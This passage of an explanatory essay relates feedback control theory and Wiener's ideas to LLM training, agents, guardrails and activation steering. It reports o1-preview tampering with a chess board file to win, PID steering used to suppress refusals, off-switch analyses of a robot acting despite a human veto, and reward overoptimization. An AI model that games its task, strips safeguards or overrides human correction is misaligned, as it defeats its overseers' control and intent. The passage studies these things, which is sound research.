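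*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. This outline is fair but omits the point at which people leave the loop. People compare one collection of answers, and then the reward model takes over the scoring. The language model can go through many updates after that without anyone judging its new answers. Wiener's phrase "the feedback goes through us" applies to the comparisons but not to the updates, unless developers collect new comparisons. The updates also raise the score as far as the penalty allows, rather than towards a set target.

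People can also supply the signal directly. Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, proposed a simple loop for software that recommends repairs in data-centre networks. Each situation has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score moves a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 when an operator approves the recommendation, and toward 0 when the operator overrides it. With a fraction of 0.1, an override lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.72. The recommendations improved in a simulation, but a program played the operator, so this is weak evidence about real operators.

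### Agents that act, observe and revise

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a task. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works, but its *context* changes. The context is the text available to the model at each step, including the instructions, earlier actions and their results. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose title plays on Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, describes a loop in which the model chooses an action based on the context, the environment returns a result, and the result joins the context for the model's next choice.

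Programming is the clearest example of an AI agent using feedback to correct its work. The agent edits some code, a program runs the tests, and the agent reads which tests failed before it makes the next edit. If three tests fail because a date is in the wrong time zone, the next edit should deal with time zones. Tests are an unusually good signal because the result is quick and nobody has to interpret it.

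Even so, the loop is effectively open if feedback arrives but doesn't change the action. Wang and colleagues use the term *feedback blindness* for cases in which the test results enter the context but the model produces its previous plan again. A similar failure occurs when a command returns an error code and the agent goes on to the next command on its list. A railway signalman would do the same if he saw from his telltale that the switch had frozen and pulled the next lever anyway.

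Their remedy relies on the *harness*, the software around a model that runs its tools and passes back the results. The harness would run the tests after every edit and, if one failed, reject further edits until the model had written down which test failed, why, and how it planned to fix it. This would make the failure harder to ignore, though the model could still write a wrong diagnosis.

Long tasks can also lead to *goal drift*. As the original instructions become a smaller part of the context, the agent may start working toward a more immediate goal, such as getting the current block of code to compile. Wang and colleagues recommend restating the specification every 20 to 50 steps, along with lists of what is finished, pending and failing. If the same requirements keep failing, a slower outer loop should reformulate the goal or refer the problem to a person. They take this arrangement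 from Ashby, who described a fast loop that keeps a system within its limits and a slow loop that changes those limits when the fast one keeps failing.

Repeated correction may also never produce the desired result. Amo Alonso and Pavone tested how formal turn-by-turn corrections could make the writing of Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They sampled many conversations and recorded which levels of formality the model reached. After five turns, the levels it could reach from at least 90 percent of starting prompts covered barely half the formality range.

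The method has a statistical guarantee. If there are ten possible levels, for example, 51 sampled conversations are enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, every level that occurs in at least a tenth of conversations. An "unreachable" level is therefore one that is rare under the corrections the researchers sampled, and a more skilful instruction might still reach it.

### Guardrails that replace an unsafe action

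A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use. Most guardrails respond to danger by blocking the output, but this is not always safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed, where doing nothing can cause a crash.

Their alternative, ReGuard, adapts the *safety filter* from control engineering. A monitor predicts whether a proposed action would still leave a way to avoid failure later. If not, a fallback controller replaces the action with a safer one.

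The monitor estimates a safety margin over the whole future. Suppose a car could turn left and pass 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, go straight and pass half a metre from it, or turn right and hit a wall. The car's safety value is 2 metres, the closest approach on the best available course. If the value is negative, no course avoids a failure. The guardrail thus corrects a predicted error instead of a present one, much like Wiener's anticipatory feedback.

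Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard in a simulated driving task. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the outcomes of simulated drives. At each step the model received a text description of the car's position, its heading and the nearby obstacles, then steered left, right or straight ahead. When ReGuard drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A controller with access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2 percent. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and not trained on the task, succeeded in 39.5 percent. That comparison shows the value of training on consequences, but it is weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would drive.

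The monitor was much less reliable than the overall result suggests. It correctly passed 99 percent of the actions that the fallback controller could recover from, but caught only 56 percent of those that the controller could not recover from. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimated the controller's ability to rescue the car.

In another test, other language models drove, and the same guardrail stepped in only when its monitor predicted failure. It achieved the highest success rate with every model. A conventional guardrail that stopped the car had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened, and it did not help more cars reach the goal. Adding a recovery controller to the conventional guardrail helped little, because the guardrail's monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to recover.

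In another version of the experiment, ReGuard could only give advice, and a language model played the human driver. Success rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, with ReGuard intervening at 62.1 percent of steps. But ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

### Steering a model while it writes

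Unlike guardrails, which work on whole actions, *activation steering* works inside the model by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as it processes a text. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Researchers can often find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a feature such as toxicity, for example by subtracting the average activations for harmless text from those for toxic text. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction makes toxic output less likely. The usual method applies the same push to every token, which tends to make the writing worse.

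Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built a feedback controller, CLABS, that decides which tokens to push. At each token it measures how well the activations match the desired behaviour, compares the reading with a set level, and calculates

probability of a push = base rate + κp × (present error) + κi × (running average of recent errors)

This is proportional and integral correction, except that older errors count for less and less in the running average. Suppose the base rate is 0.2, both gains are 0.2, and each new error makes up a tenth of the running average. If one token falls short by one unit after a stretch on target, the probability of a push is 0.42. If ten tokens in a row fall short by that much, the probability reaches 0.53. A lasting drift therefore gets more correction than a brief dip.

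The researchers tested CLABS on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, by using it to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. Every method pushed the same share of tokens in the same direction and with the same strength, so only the choice of tokens differed. At the smallest share, choosing tokens by feedback had two to three times the effect of choosing them at random. On the emotion tasks, CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect by pushing about half the tokens.

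CLABS also did less damage to the writing. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. In a test of toxicity steering on Gemma, perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered. When half the tokens were steered, it was 30.2 with random choice, 23.9 with CLABS, and 24.5 with a simpler rule that used only the present error. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from using the model's state. Using past errors as well helped mainly when the controller could steer few tokens.

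A still faster loop corrects the activations between one layer and the next. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a controller that estimates a feature from the activations and acts only when the estimate is outside an allowed range, making the smallest change that brings it back inside. If the estimate for negativity is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the controller lowers it by 0.3. They report that this made the text of Llama-3-8B less negative without making it less natural, and slowed a simulated robot without reducing its success rate.

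*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also applies feedback to robot models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Its learned controller steered behaviour and kept task success above the unsteered level, whereas earlier fixed interventions had reduced task success. However, the controller had to be trained separately for each task, and the researchers tested only a few kinds of behaviour.

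*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses all three parts of a PID controller and treats the layers as steps in time. The error at each layer is the average difference between the activations for desired and undesired prompts. The correction combines the error at the present layer (the proportional term), the sum of the errors at earlier layers (the integral term), and the change in error since the previous layer (the derivative term). Nguyen, Vu and colleagues showed that several popular steering methods amount to proportional correction alone, which leaves some error.

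They tested the method on 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the share of outputs that a specialised classifier and a general language model each labelled toxic.

| Model | Measured by | Unsteered | Proportional only | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language-model judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
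| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama 3 8B | Language-model judge | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

PID steering cut toxicity about eightfold as measured by the classifier, but only 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama as measured by the judge. Proportional correction achieved most of the reduction, and the extra gain from the integral and derivative terms was sometimes smaller than the variation between runs. Steering also slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.1 to 51.3 percent for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 percent for Llama.

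Nguyen and colleagues calculated their corrections in advance, from average activations on training prompts. In the toxicity experiment, the model then received the same corrections whatever it was writing. Although they call their design closed-loop, and feedback did shape the corrections, the running system was open loop in Wiener's sense. CLABS, by contrast, takes a new reading at every token.

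A steering controller works toward whatever goal its operator gives it. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used PID steering to suppress refusals, and their attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 94.9 percent of the time.

### Proposals for a common theory

Most of these controllers deal with one loop at a time, and several researchers have proposed ways to study the loops together. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that training alone cannot guarantee safe behaviour, because what is safe depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and nobody can list all of these in advance. A trained model does respond to circumstances described in its prompt, so training can cover more than their argument may imply. But detecting that a particular run is going wrong requires a measurement during the run, which training cannot provide.

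Amo Alonso and Pavone also point out that separate controllers can interfere with each other. Suppose a user asks for an angry letter of complaint while a controller between the model's layers is suppressing negativity. Each time the user asks for a stronger letter, the inner controller softens it. Engineers have long known how to design one control loop inside another, such as a ship's rudder loop inside its course loop. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that nobody has yet applied those methods to a combined controller for all four axes.

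Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) covers a wider range, with a ten-layer "alignment control stack" that runs from computer hardware through training and model behaviour to groups of interacting agents and public governance. Perrier sorts loops by where people can measure something and intervene, whereas Amo Alonso and Pavone sort them mainly by speed. Perrier's scheme makes it easier to see dependencies that cross organisational boundaries. For example, poor training data can undermine a good output filter, and a harm discovered in society may require a change to the data several layers below.

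The "agent cybernetics" of Wang and colleagues derives advice for building agents from classical principles. They describe the reward model as a regulator of the policy, which itself regulates the agent's surroundings. From this they conclude that the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how far an agent can improve itself, and that work on the reward model is likely to help more than the same amount of work on scaling up the policy. The first conclusion fits the general result that a high-gain loop is only about as accurate as its measurement. The second is a prediction about where effort is most useful, which can't be established from feedback theory without data.

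All three are proposals for organising research. The individual controllers have experimental support, but nobody has shown that a system designed according to one of these proposals is safer than one built by trial and error.

### What the guarantees assume

To guarantee that a feedback loop will settle, control engineers normally rely on a usable model of the controlled system and a measurable target, but neither is fully available for language models.

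Eshraghi and colleagues proved that CLABS is stable if each reading is a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus a fixed amount for each push, plus random noise. They also gave explicit limits for the gains. They proved that some average error generally remains, because a running average that forgets old errors can stop growing before the error is gone. For example, if 0.8 of each reading carries over, a push adds 0.5, the unsteered level is one unit below the goal, and the base rate and proportional gain are both 0.2, the remaining error is 0.33 without the running average and 0.25 with a running average that has a gain of 0.2. They say the guarantee applies to the linear approximation, not to the full process of generating text.

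The proofs by Nguyen and colleagues concern the average difference between two sets of prompts. They assume that each layer's effect on small differences is roughly linear and bounded. Under those conditions, integral correction cancels the part of a steady disturbance that the controller can reach, and derivative correction does not increase the first overshoot. But the average error can be zero even when every prompt has an error, for example if half the prompts are one unit too high and half are one unit too low.

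The theory behind ReGuard defines exactly which situations are still safe, but the trained monitor only approximates this boundary, and the approximation was rough enough to miss some unsafe actions. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many agent tasks lack. Perrier illustrates his proposal with a toy calculation in which a model's safety score is a known linear function of its weights plus noise, but no one has such a function for a real language model.

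Steering cannot rely on a large gain to get around this, even though Wiener's algebra shows that a loop with a large gain hardly depends on the details of the system inside it. Pushing every token made Gemma's writing much less fluent, so stronger correction can ruin the text even if the controlled feature never oscillates. A single steering controller holds one reading near its goal but does not measure many other qualities of the text that users care about.

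Control theory carries over best to tasks where the target is a definite quantity, such as a car's distance from an obstacle, the total in a shopping cart or the result of a software test. No instrument measures in the same way whether an answer is helpful, honest or harmless, so developers have to choose a classifier, a judge or a reward model as a substitute. Their choice affects the result, as it did in the PID experiment.

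## When the stated goal is not what people want

If the owners of a house want 20° but have set the thermostat to 22°, nothing inside the loop can detect the mistake, and better equipment can make the result worse. On a cold day, a heater too weak to get past 20° would suit these owners better than one strong enough to reach 22°.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that a partial and inadequate view of human purpose had done relatively little harm in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on it fully. As machines improved, engineers would have to become much better at working out what people want.

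### Wishes granted to the letter

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) retells W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father gets a talisman that grants three wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son. The company admits no responsibility but offers the family £200 in consolation.

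In feedback terms, the stated goal was £200 and the result was £200, so the measured error was zero. The father also wanted his son to live, but he had never needed to say so, because the usual ways of getting £200 would leave his son alive. Such an omission becomes dangerous when something finds an unfamiliar way to reach the goal.

This is why Wiener connected the story with machines that learn. By 1960, some checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer chose which factors the machine would consider, such as the value and mobility of pieces. The machine then used the record of past games to work out how much weight to give each factor, and it used tactics that nobody had planned.

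Wiener's most serious case was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. Wiener argued that if those rules differ from what people want for their country, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

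In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener added that the machine would take its own side's survival into account only if the definition of victory included it. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so any estimate of the damage was a guess. Wiener suggested that people might leave survival out of the definition because armies and missile companies had reasons to prefer the lower guesses. On this account, an error in the goal can come from the interests of the people who define it, not only from careless drafting.

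Adding missing conditions to a goal guards against the dangers someone has already understood, but does very little about the others. The father could wish for £200 and his son's safety, but the wish would still leave out his wife, his house and whether the money was honestly obtained. Wiener found the same weakness in failsafe devices. An engineer who knows that a pump may break can arrange for it to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought this method had very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised.

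A goal can also be right at first and wrong later. The checkers programs judged positions the same way throughout the game, which worked well while the board was full. When few pieces remained, moving into position mattered more than direct attack, and the programs became clumsy at finishing off an opponent they had nearly beaten. Wiener proposed that the machine should work out a separate policy for that stage, but someone first had to notice that the old criterion no longer fitted.

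These cases lead up to Wiener's warning about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people, having started them, lack the information to interfere effectively before the action is complete. With such a machine, he wrote, people need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers on AI have often quoted this warning, usually without the first half, which describes people's inability to interfere.

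The first half matters because it specifies when a rough goal is good enough. The couple who stopped their builder on the second day could start with incomplete instructions because they could still change them. So people can address Wiener's concern either by getting the goal right or by keeping the ability to correct it.

### Reaching a target and maximising a score

The damage from a wrong goal depends partly on whether the goal includes a point at which the machine should stop. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, uses the tank of a flush toilet to explain a goal that does. When someone flushes, the float drops with the water and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float until it closes the valve. The error is then zero, and nothing more happens until the next flush. Moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve changes the level at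 which the water stops.

The broom in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another of Wiener's examples, has no such valve. A sorcerer tells his apprentice to fill a water butt, and the boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch the water. The broom's task is only to fetch water, so it continues after the butt is full and the boy's task is done. The house floods while he tries to remember the words that would stop the broom.

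Wiener gave the industrial example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The goal omits sales, and the owner learns of the unsold stock late. Either a better goal or weekly sales figures could prevent the bankruptcy.

An invented example shows how much a stopping point is worth. Suppose that making x thousand bottles a week earns the owner x − x²/20 thousand dollars, because each additional bottle is harder to sell. Earnings peak at 10,000 bottles a week. The table compares factories that aim at a fixed output with factories that make as many bottles as they can.

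| Instruction to the factory | Weekly output | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Make 8,000 | 8,000 | $4,800 |
| Make 10,000 | 10,000 | $5,000 |
| Make 12,000 | 12,000 | $4,800 |
| Make as many as possible, with room for 20,000 | 20,000 | $0 |
| Make as many as possible, with room for 40,000 | 40,000 | −$40,000 |

An owner who sets the target a fifth above or below the best level loses only 4 percent of the profit. If the machine is instead told to maximise output, the result depends on the size of the factory, and doubling the factory's capacity turns a useless machine into a ruinous one. A machine with a target stops correcting when its output reaches that target, whereas an instruction to produce "more" sets no level at which the correction would stop.

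Much of AI training is of the second kind. The one-weight model that learned how often "morning" follows "good" had a target. Its correction was zero at a probability of 70 percent, and above that the correction pushed the probability back down. Now suppose the same model chooses between two answers that a reward model scores 1 and 0. Its average reward is p, the probability of the first answer, and the slope of this reward with respect to the weight is

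p × (1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 when p is 90 percent and about 0.01 when p is 99 percent. The push toward the first answer weakens as p rises, but it never reaches zero or reverses. The penalty for drifting from the starting model creates a stopping point, but its position depends on the size of the penalty and the scores. That point can be set without anyone asking whether users would want more or less of the quality being rewarded.

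Developers have a good reason to train this way, because nobody knows the correct amount of helpfulness. People who compare two answers say only which they prefer, not how much helpfulness would be enough. Some rewards do have a maximum. For example, a coding agent can stop once its program passes all the tests. Even then, training over thousands of tasks favours any method that raises the pass rate.

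One proposal is to give AI systems set points, like a thermostat's, so that the score falls as the system moves above or below a chosen level. This would limit the harm from overdoing what the goal names, such as making too many bottles in the bottle factory, but it would not protect what the goal leaves out. The father's wish for £200 was a set point, and the paw delivered exactly that amount through his son's death. Victory in a war game is also a condition that a machine can reach and then stop, regardless of the losses.

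A target may also fail to stop a capable machine because the machine can't be certain it has reached it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI system that has to make exactly one million paperclips. If the system maximises the probability that it has succeeded, it has reason to keep working after the millionth, because it may have miscounted. It can recount, then build better counting instruments, and each step raises the probability a little. The float valve avoids this problem because it responds to the water level without estimating whether its own reading is right. A machine that plans would need a rule for when it is sure enough to stop.

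Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed another kind of limit in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those that competent people might suggest, and picks at random from the best-scoring tenth. If one ordinary plan in a million would be a disaster, at most one in 100,000 of the plans in that tenth can be. A maximiser, which searches for the plan with the highest score, has no such guarantee, because that plan may be the disastrous one. But the quantilizer gives up the best plans along with the strangest, and its guarantee weakens if more of the ordinary plans it starts from are disastrous.

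### A chess game won by editing the board

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually work out what people leave unsaid. A model asked for ways to raise £200 will suggest selling a bicycle or taking an extra shift. This is a good argument that Wiener's fables have dated, but a system that can describe the intended goal does not necessarily act on it.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player. The agents could type commands on the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in more than a third of its games, although nobody had suggested it. Most of these attempts failed. In some successful ones, the agent overwrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces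 to give its side a winning advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

The model was told to win, and the designers meant it to win by playing chess. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was to beat the engine, not necessarily to do so fairly. A lack of understanding is therefore a poor explanation for what it did. DeepSeek's R1 also tampered without being given a hint, though less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

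The set-up arguably invited this. The agents faced an opponent they could not beat, had free access to the computer and were not told to leave the files alone, so a person might have taken the task for a hacking puzzle. That is a fair reason not to read much into the rates, and all four models were long out of date by late 2026. It is a weaker defence of the instruction, because people rarely think to forbid a shortcut until someone has taken it, which was also the father's difficulty with his wish.

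Wiener expected a game-playing machine to ignore everything except "victory according to the rules". The chess agents were less constrained, because the computer enforced the rules of chess on moves but not on changes to the file.

### Whose goal is it?

It seems natural to say that the chess agent's goal was to win. Under the definition Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed in 1943, this means only that an observer can interpret its behaviour as directed to a certain final condition. Several philosophers thought that such a definition failed to capture what a purpose is, and their objections bear on who is entitled to say that a machine has the wrong goal.

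Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticized the definition as too loose. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that the essay never explains the "correlation" an object must reach with something else, and he took it to mean only that the two stand in some relation. On that reading, almost anything that comes to rest would have a goal.

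*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) recounts two of Taylor's counterexamples. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had named the roulette wheel and the clock as things without purposeful behaviour. Taylor replied that by their definition the wheel would acquire a purpose if someone added a weight to it. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January would also acquire one, since it would have reached a definite relation to an event.

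Taylor also raised the problem of absent goals. The 1943 essay describes signals that come from the goal, as light comes from a target. But the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had observed in 1918 that a person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin in the room. No signal can come from a missing pin, so the person's purpose cannot depend on one. Taylor's own account of purpose relied on desires and beliefs, including ones that a person has never put into words.

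Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They conceded his point about the weighted roulette wheel and, according to Nahas, revised their classification to include passive objects with a purpose, such as the wheel or a compass needle. But they insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the inner nature of whatever performs it.

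Their best argument, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a question about a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a mechanism with sense organs and controls. Either way, the man has to jump, and he can predict that the car will turn when he does.

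This is convincing as far as prediction goes, and it also suggests an answer to the clock example. If someone pushes the hands of the broken clock past midnight, nothing brings them back, whereas the car returns to its pursuit after every dodge. The counterexample therefore doesn't refute the narrower idea of behaviour controlled by error, even if it refutes the broad definition of purpose. The weighted wheel is harder to exclude, because it swings back when someone disturbs it.

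Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about the nature of living things, made a different objection in an essay first published in 1953. As Nahas reports it, Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing "serving a purpose" with carrying one out. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking a ship. Jonas connected purpose with need. An animal that fails to catch its prey will starve, so the outcome matters to the animal, whereas a torpedo loses nothing if it misses. Nahas agrees that a goal must originate in an agent, and argues that the purposes of artefacts depend on the purposes of the living things that make and use them.

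The dispute affects how to read the phrase "desired outcome", which is common in descriptions of feedback. It can mean the result people want, the setting they gave the machine, or the state toward which the machine moves. Rosenblueth and Wiener's method identifies the third. Suppose a torpedo circles back and homes in on the submarine that fired it. Its measured error falls to zero on impact, and an observer who knows nothing of navies would find its behaviour purposeful. The observer would need to know what the crew wanted to call this a failure.

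Testing an AI system can show an observer what it tends to bring about, which may be enough to predict the danger, but it can't show whether that tendency is a mistake. A weighted roulette wheel behaves the same way whether the casino ordered the weight or the manufacturer made an error, and the only way to find out which is to ask people. Their answers may also conflict. The bottle factory's owner, workers and neighbours could all want different outputs, and the true error would then be a different size for each of them.

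Wiener came close to Jonas's concern in *God and Golem, Inc.* He described the wish to escape blame for a dangerous decision by leaving it to chance, to superiors, or to a device that one cannot fully understand but that seems objective. A firing squad does this when some of its members receive blank cartridges. Talk of what a machine "wants" can serve the same end, because it makes a goal that someone chose sound like the machine's own.

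### Leaving the machine uncertain about the goal

People who cannot write a goal down may still recognise a good result. Wiener discussed this problem in machine translation, which he thought would need a learning machine and therefore a criterion of good translation. He did not believe linguists could supply a complete set of rules. As a partial test, he suggested that one machine translate English into Danish and an independent machine translate it back, so that an English reader could compare the result with the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. For example, two machines that left the English text unchanged would pass it.

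Wiener preferred to include an expert translator as a critic, who would teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. Nobody would then have to state the whole goal in advance, because part of it would stay in the translator's judgment and the machine would learn that part from corrections.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned a similar idea into a general design principle. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that developers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective. He proposed that machines instead aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about those preferences, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. Researchers call this arrangement an *assistance game*. The person and the machine both do well if the person's preferences are satisfied, but only the person knows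 what they are.

This changes what a correction means. When the couple stopped work on the cupboard, a builder trying to find out what they wanted would have learned something about the window, while a builder with the fixed goal of finishing the plan would have lost a day. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback is only partly like the first builder, because it learns a reward from people's comparisons but then maximises that reward as if there were nothing more to learn about what they want.

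Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), including Russell, examined the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine has a plan that is worth an unknown amount U to a person, while switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and allows the plan only when U is positive, the three choices are worth

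act = average of U

switch off = 0

wait = average of U, counting every negative value as 0

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

Suppose a robot is about to install the cupboard. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the couple will like the result, which would be worth 10 to them, and a 30 percent chance that the cupboard will block light they care about, which would be worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the couple will stop the work in the bad case. The difference of 4.5 is the average harm that their veto prevents, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone even though nobody has told it to obey.

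If the robot were certain that the couple would like the cupboard, acting and waiting would both be worth 10. The veto would add nothing, and if asking had even a slight downside, acting would be better. So the robot's reason to defer comes from its uncertainty, and it could lose that reason if it became certain.

Human mistakes make this happen sooner. The table shows the same choice at three levels of uncertainty, first with a couple who always judge correctly and then with a couple who judge wrongly one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad.

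| Probability that the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait, couple never wrong | Wait, couple wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 8.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the couple are fallible, the robot does better by acting at once when it estimates the risk at below about 7 percent, because the expected loss from their mistaken vetoes then exceeds the expected gain from their correct ones. Wiener had used slavery to illustrate the general problem. Slaveholders wanted a slave to be both intelligent and submissive, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

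Russell's side has a reasonable answer to this part of the objection. If the robot's estimates are right, the couple are better off when it goes ahead, and it defers less only as deference becomes less necessary. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that infers an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows every order. Russell also expects some uncertainty to remain, because people's preferences are complicated and change over time. A robot that allowed for this would never be entirely certain about the cupboard.

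The answer is weaker if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the robot puts the risk at 1 percent because its model of human preferences leaves out daylight, while the real risk is 30 percent. It will act at once and achieve 2.5 on average, whereas waiting for the fallible couple would have achieved 5.9. Their objections may not help, since with this model the robot can only interpret a veto as a mistake or as a sign of some other preference. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases of this kind, in which a programmer's error in the model of preferences removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The designers still face a version of the old problem, because they must now state correctly what the machine should be uncertain about.

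Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot might detect some of these errors from a person's orders, for instance when no preferences in its model could explain them. They suggested that the robot should lean toward obedience in the meantime. Carey wanted obedience to a shutdown command to depend on something much smaller than a complete model of human preferences, ideally a single component that people can check.

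A fixed rule of obedience would make the expected result worse when the robot is right. In the cupboard example, a robot that correctly puts the risk at 5 percent loses about 0.3 by waiting for the fallible couple. If the risk is really 30 percent, waiting gains about 3.4. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance that the robot has underestimated the risk in this way is more than about 8 percent. A robot that included this chance in its calculation would wait without any rule. The rule is for a robot whose model leaves the possibility out, and the robot's designers have to judge how likely that is.

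## When the signal does not measure the outcome

A feedback loop with the right goal can still settle at the wrong value if its sensor is wrong. For example, a thermostat correctly set to 20° can hold the room at 22° if its thermometer hangs by a cold window and reads 2° too low.

### Why stronger correction follows the sensor

Stronger correction reduces the effect of disturbances but lets more of a sensor error through. At a loop gain of L, 1/(1 + L) of a disturbance's effect remains, and L/(1 + L) of a sensor error shows up in the room's temperature.

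| Loop gain | Share of a disturbance that remains | Share of a sensor error that reaches the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

The two shares always add up to 100 percent, so a stronger loop makes the room's temperature depend less on the weather and more on the thermometer.

The best gain depends on how accurate the thermometer is. Suppose that disturbances and sensor errors are independent, have a typical size (standard deviation) of 2° each, and last long enough for the loop to settle. The room is then typically 2° off without correction, because of the disturbances, and also 2° off with very strong correction, because its temperature follows the thermometer's errors. A loop gain of 1 halves the effect of each, leaving a combined typical error of 1.4°, the lowest any gain can achieve. If the thermometer's typical error were 0.2°, the best gain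 would be 100.

Wang and colleagues draw a related conclusion from information theory. A controller cannot reduce uncertainty by more than the amount of information in its signal, so engineers should make sure the signal is adequate before they refine the controller.

### Choosing by a proxy

A reward model's score and the number of tests a program passes are *proxies*, measurable quantities that developers use in place of what people care about. Developers choose or reinforce whatever scores highest on them.

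The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How true this is depends on the errors in the measure.

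Suppose a model writes many answers to a question. Their quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise of the same size. An answer that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, 10 points better than the rest and 10 points luckier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula:

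real gain = apparent gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has the same standard deviation as the quality, half of an apparent gain is real. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the quality, 80 percent is real, and if it has twice the standard deviation, 20 percent is.

Under these assumptions, the score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing from more answers always helps. This changes if the noise has *heavy tails*, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the scorer that adds between 100 and 10,000 points, whatever the answer's quality. The table shows the average result of picking the top-scoring answer.

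| Answers to choose from | Apparent gain, normal noise | Real gain, normal noise | Real gain if 1 answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 16.0 |
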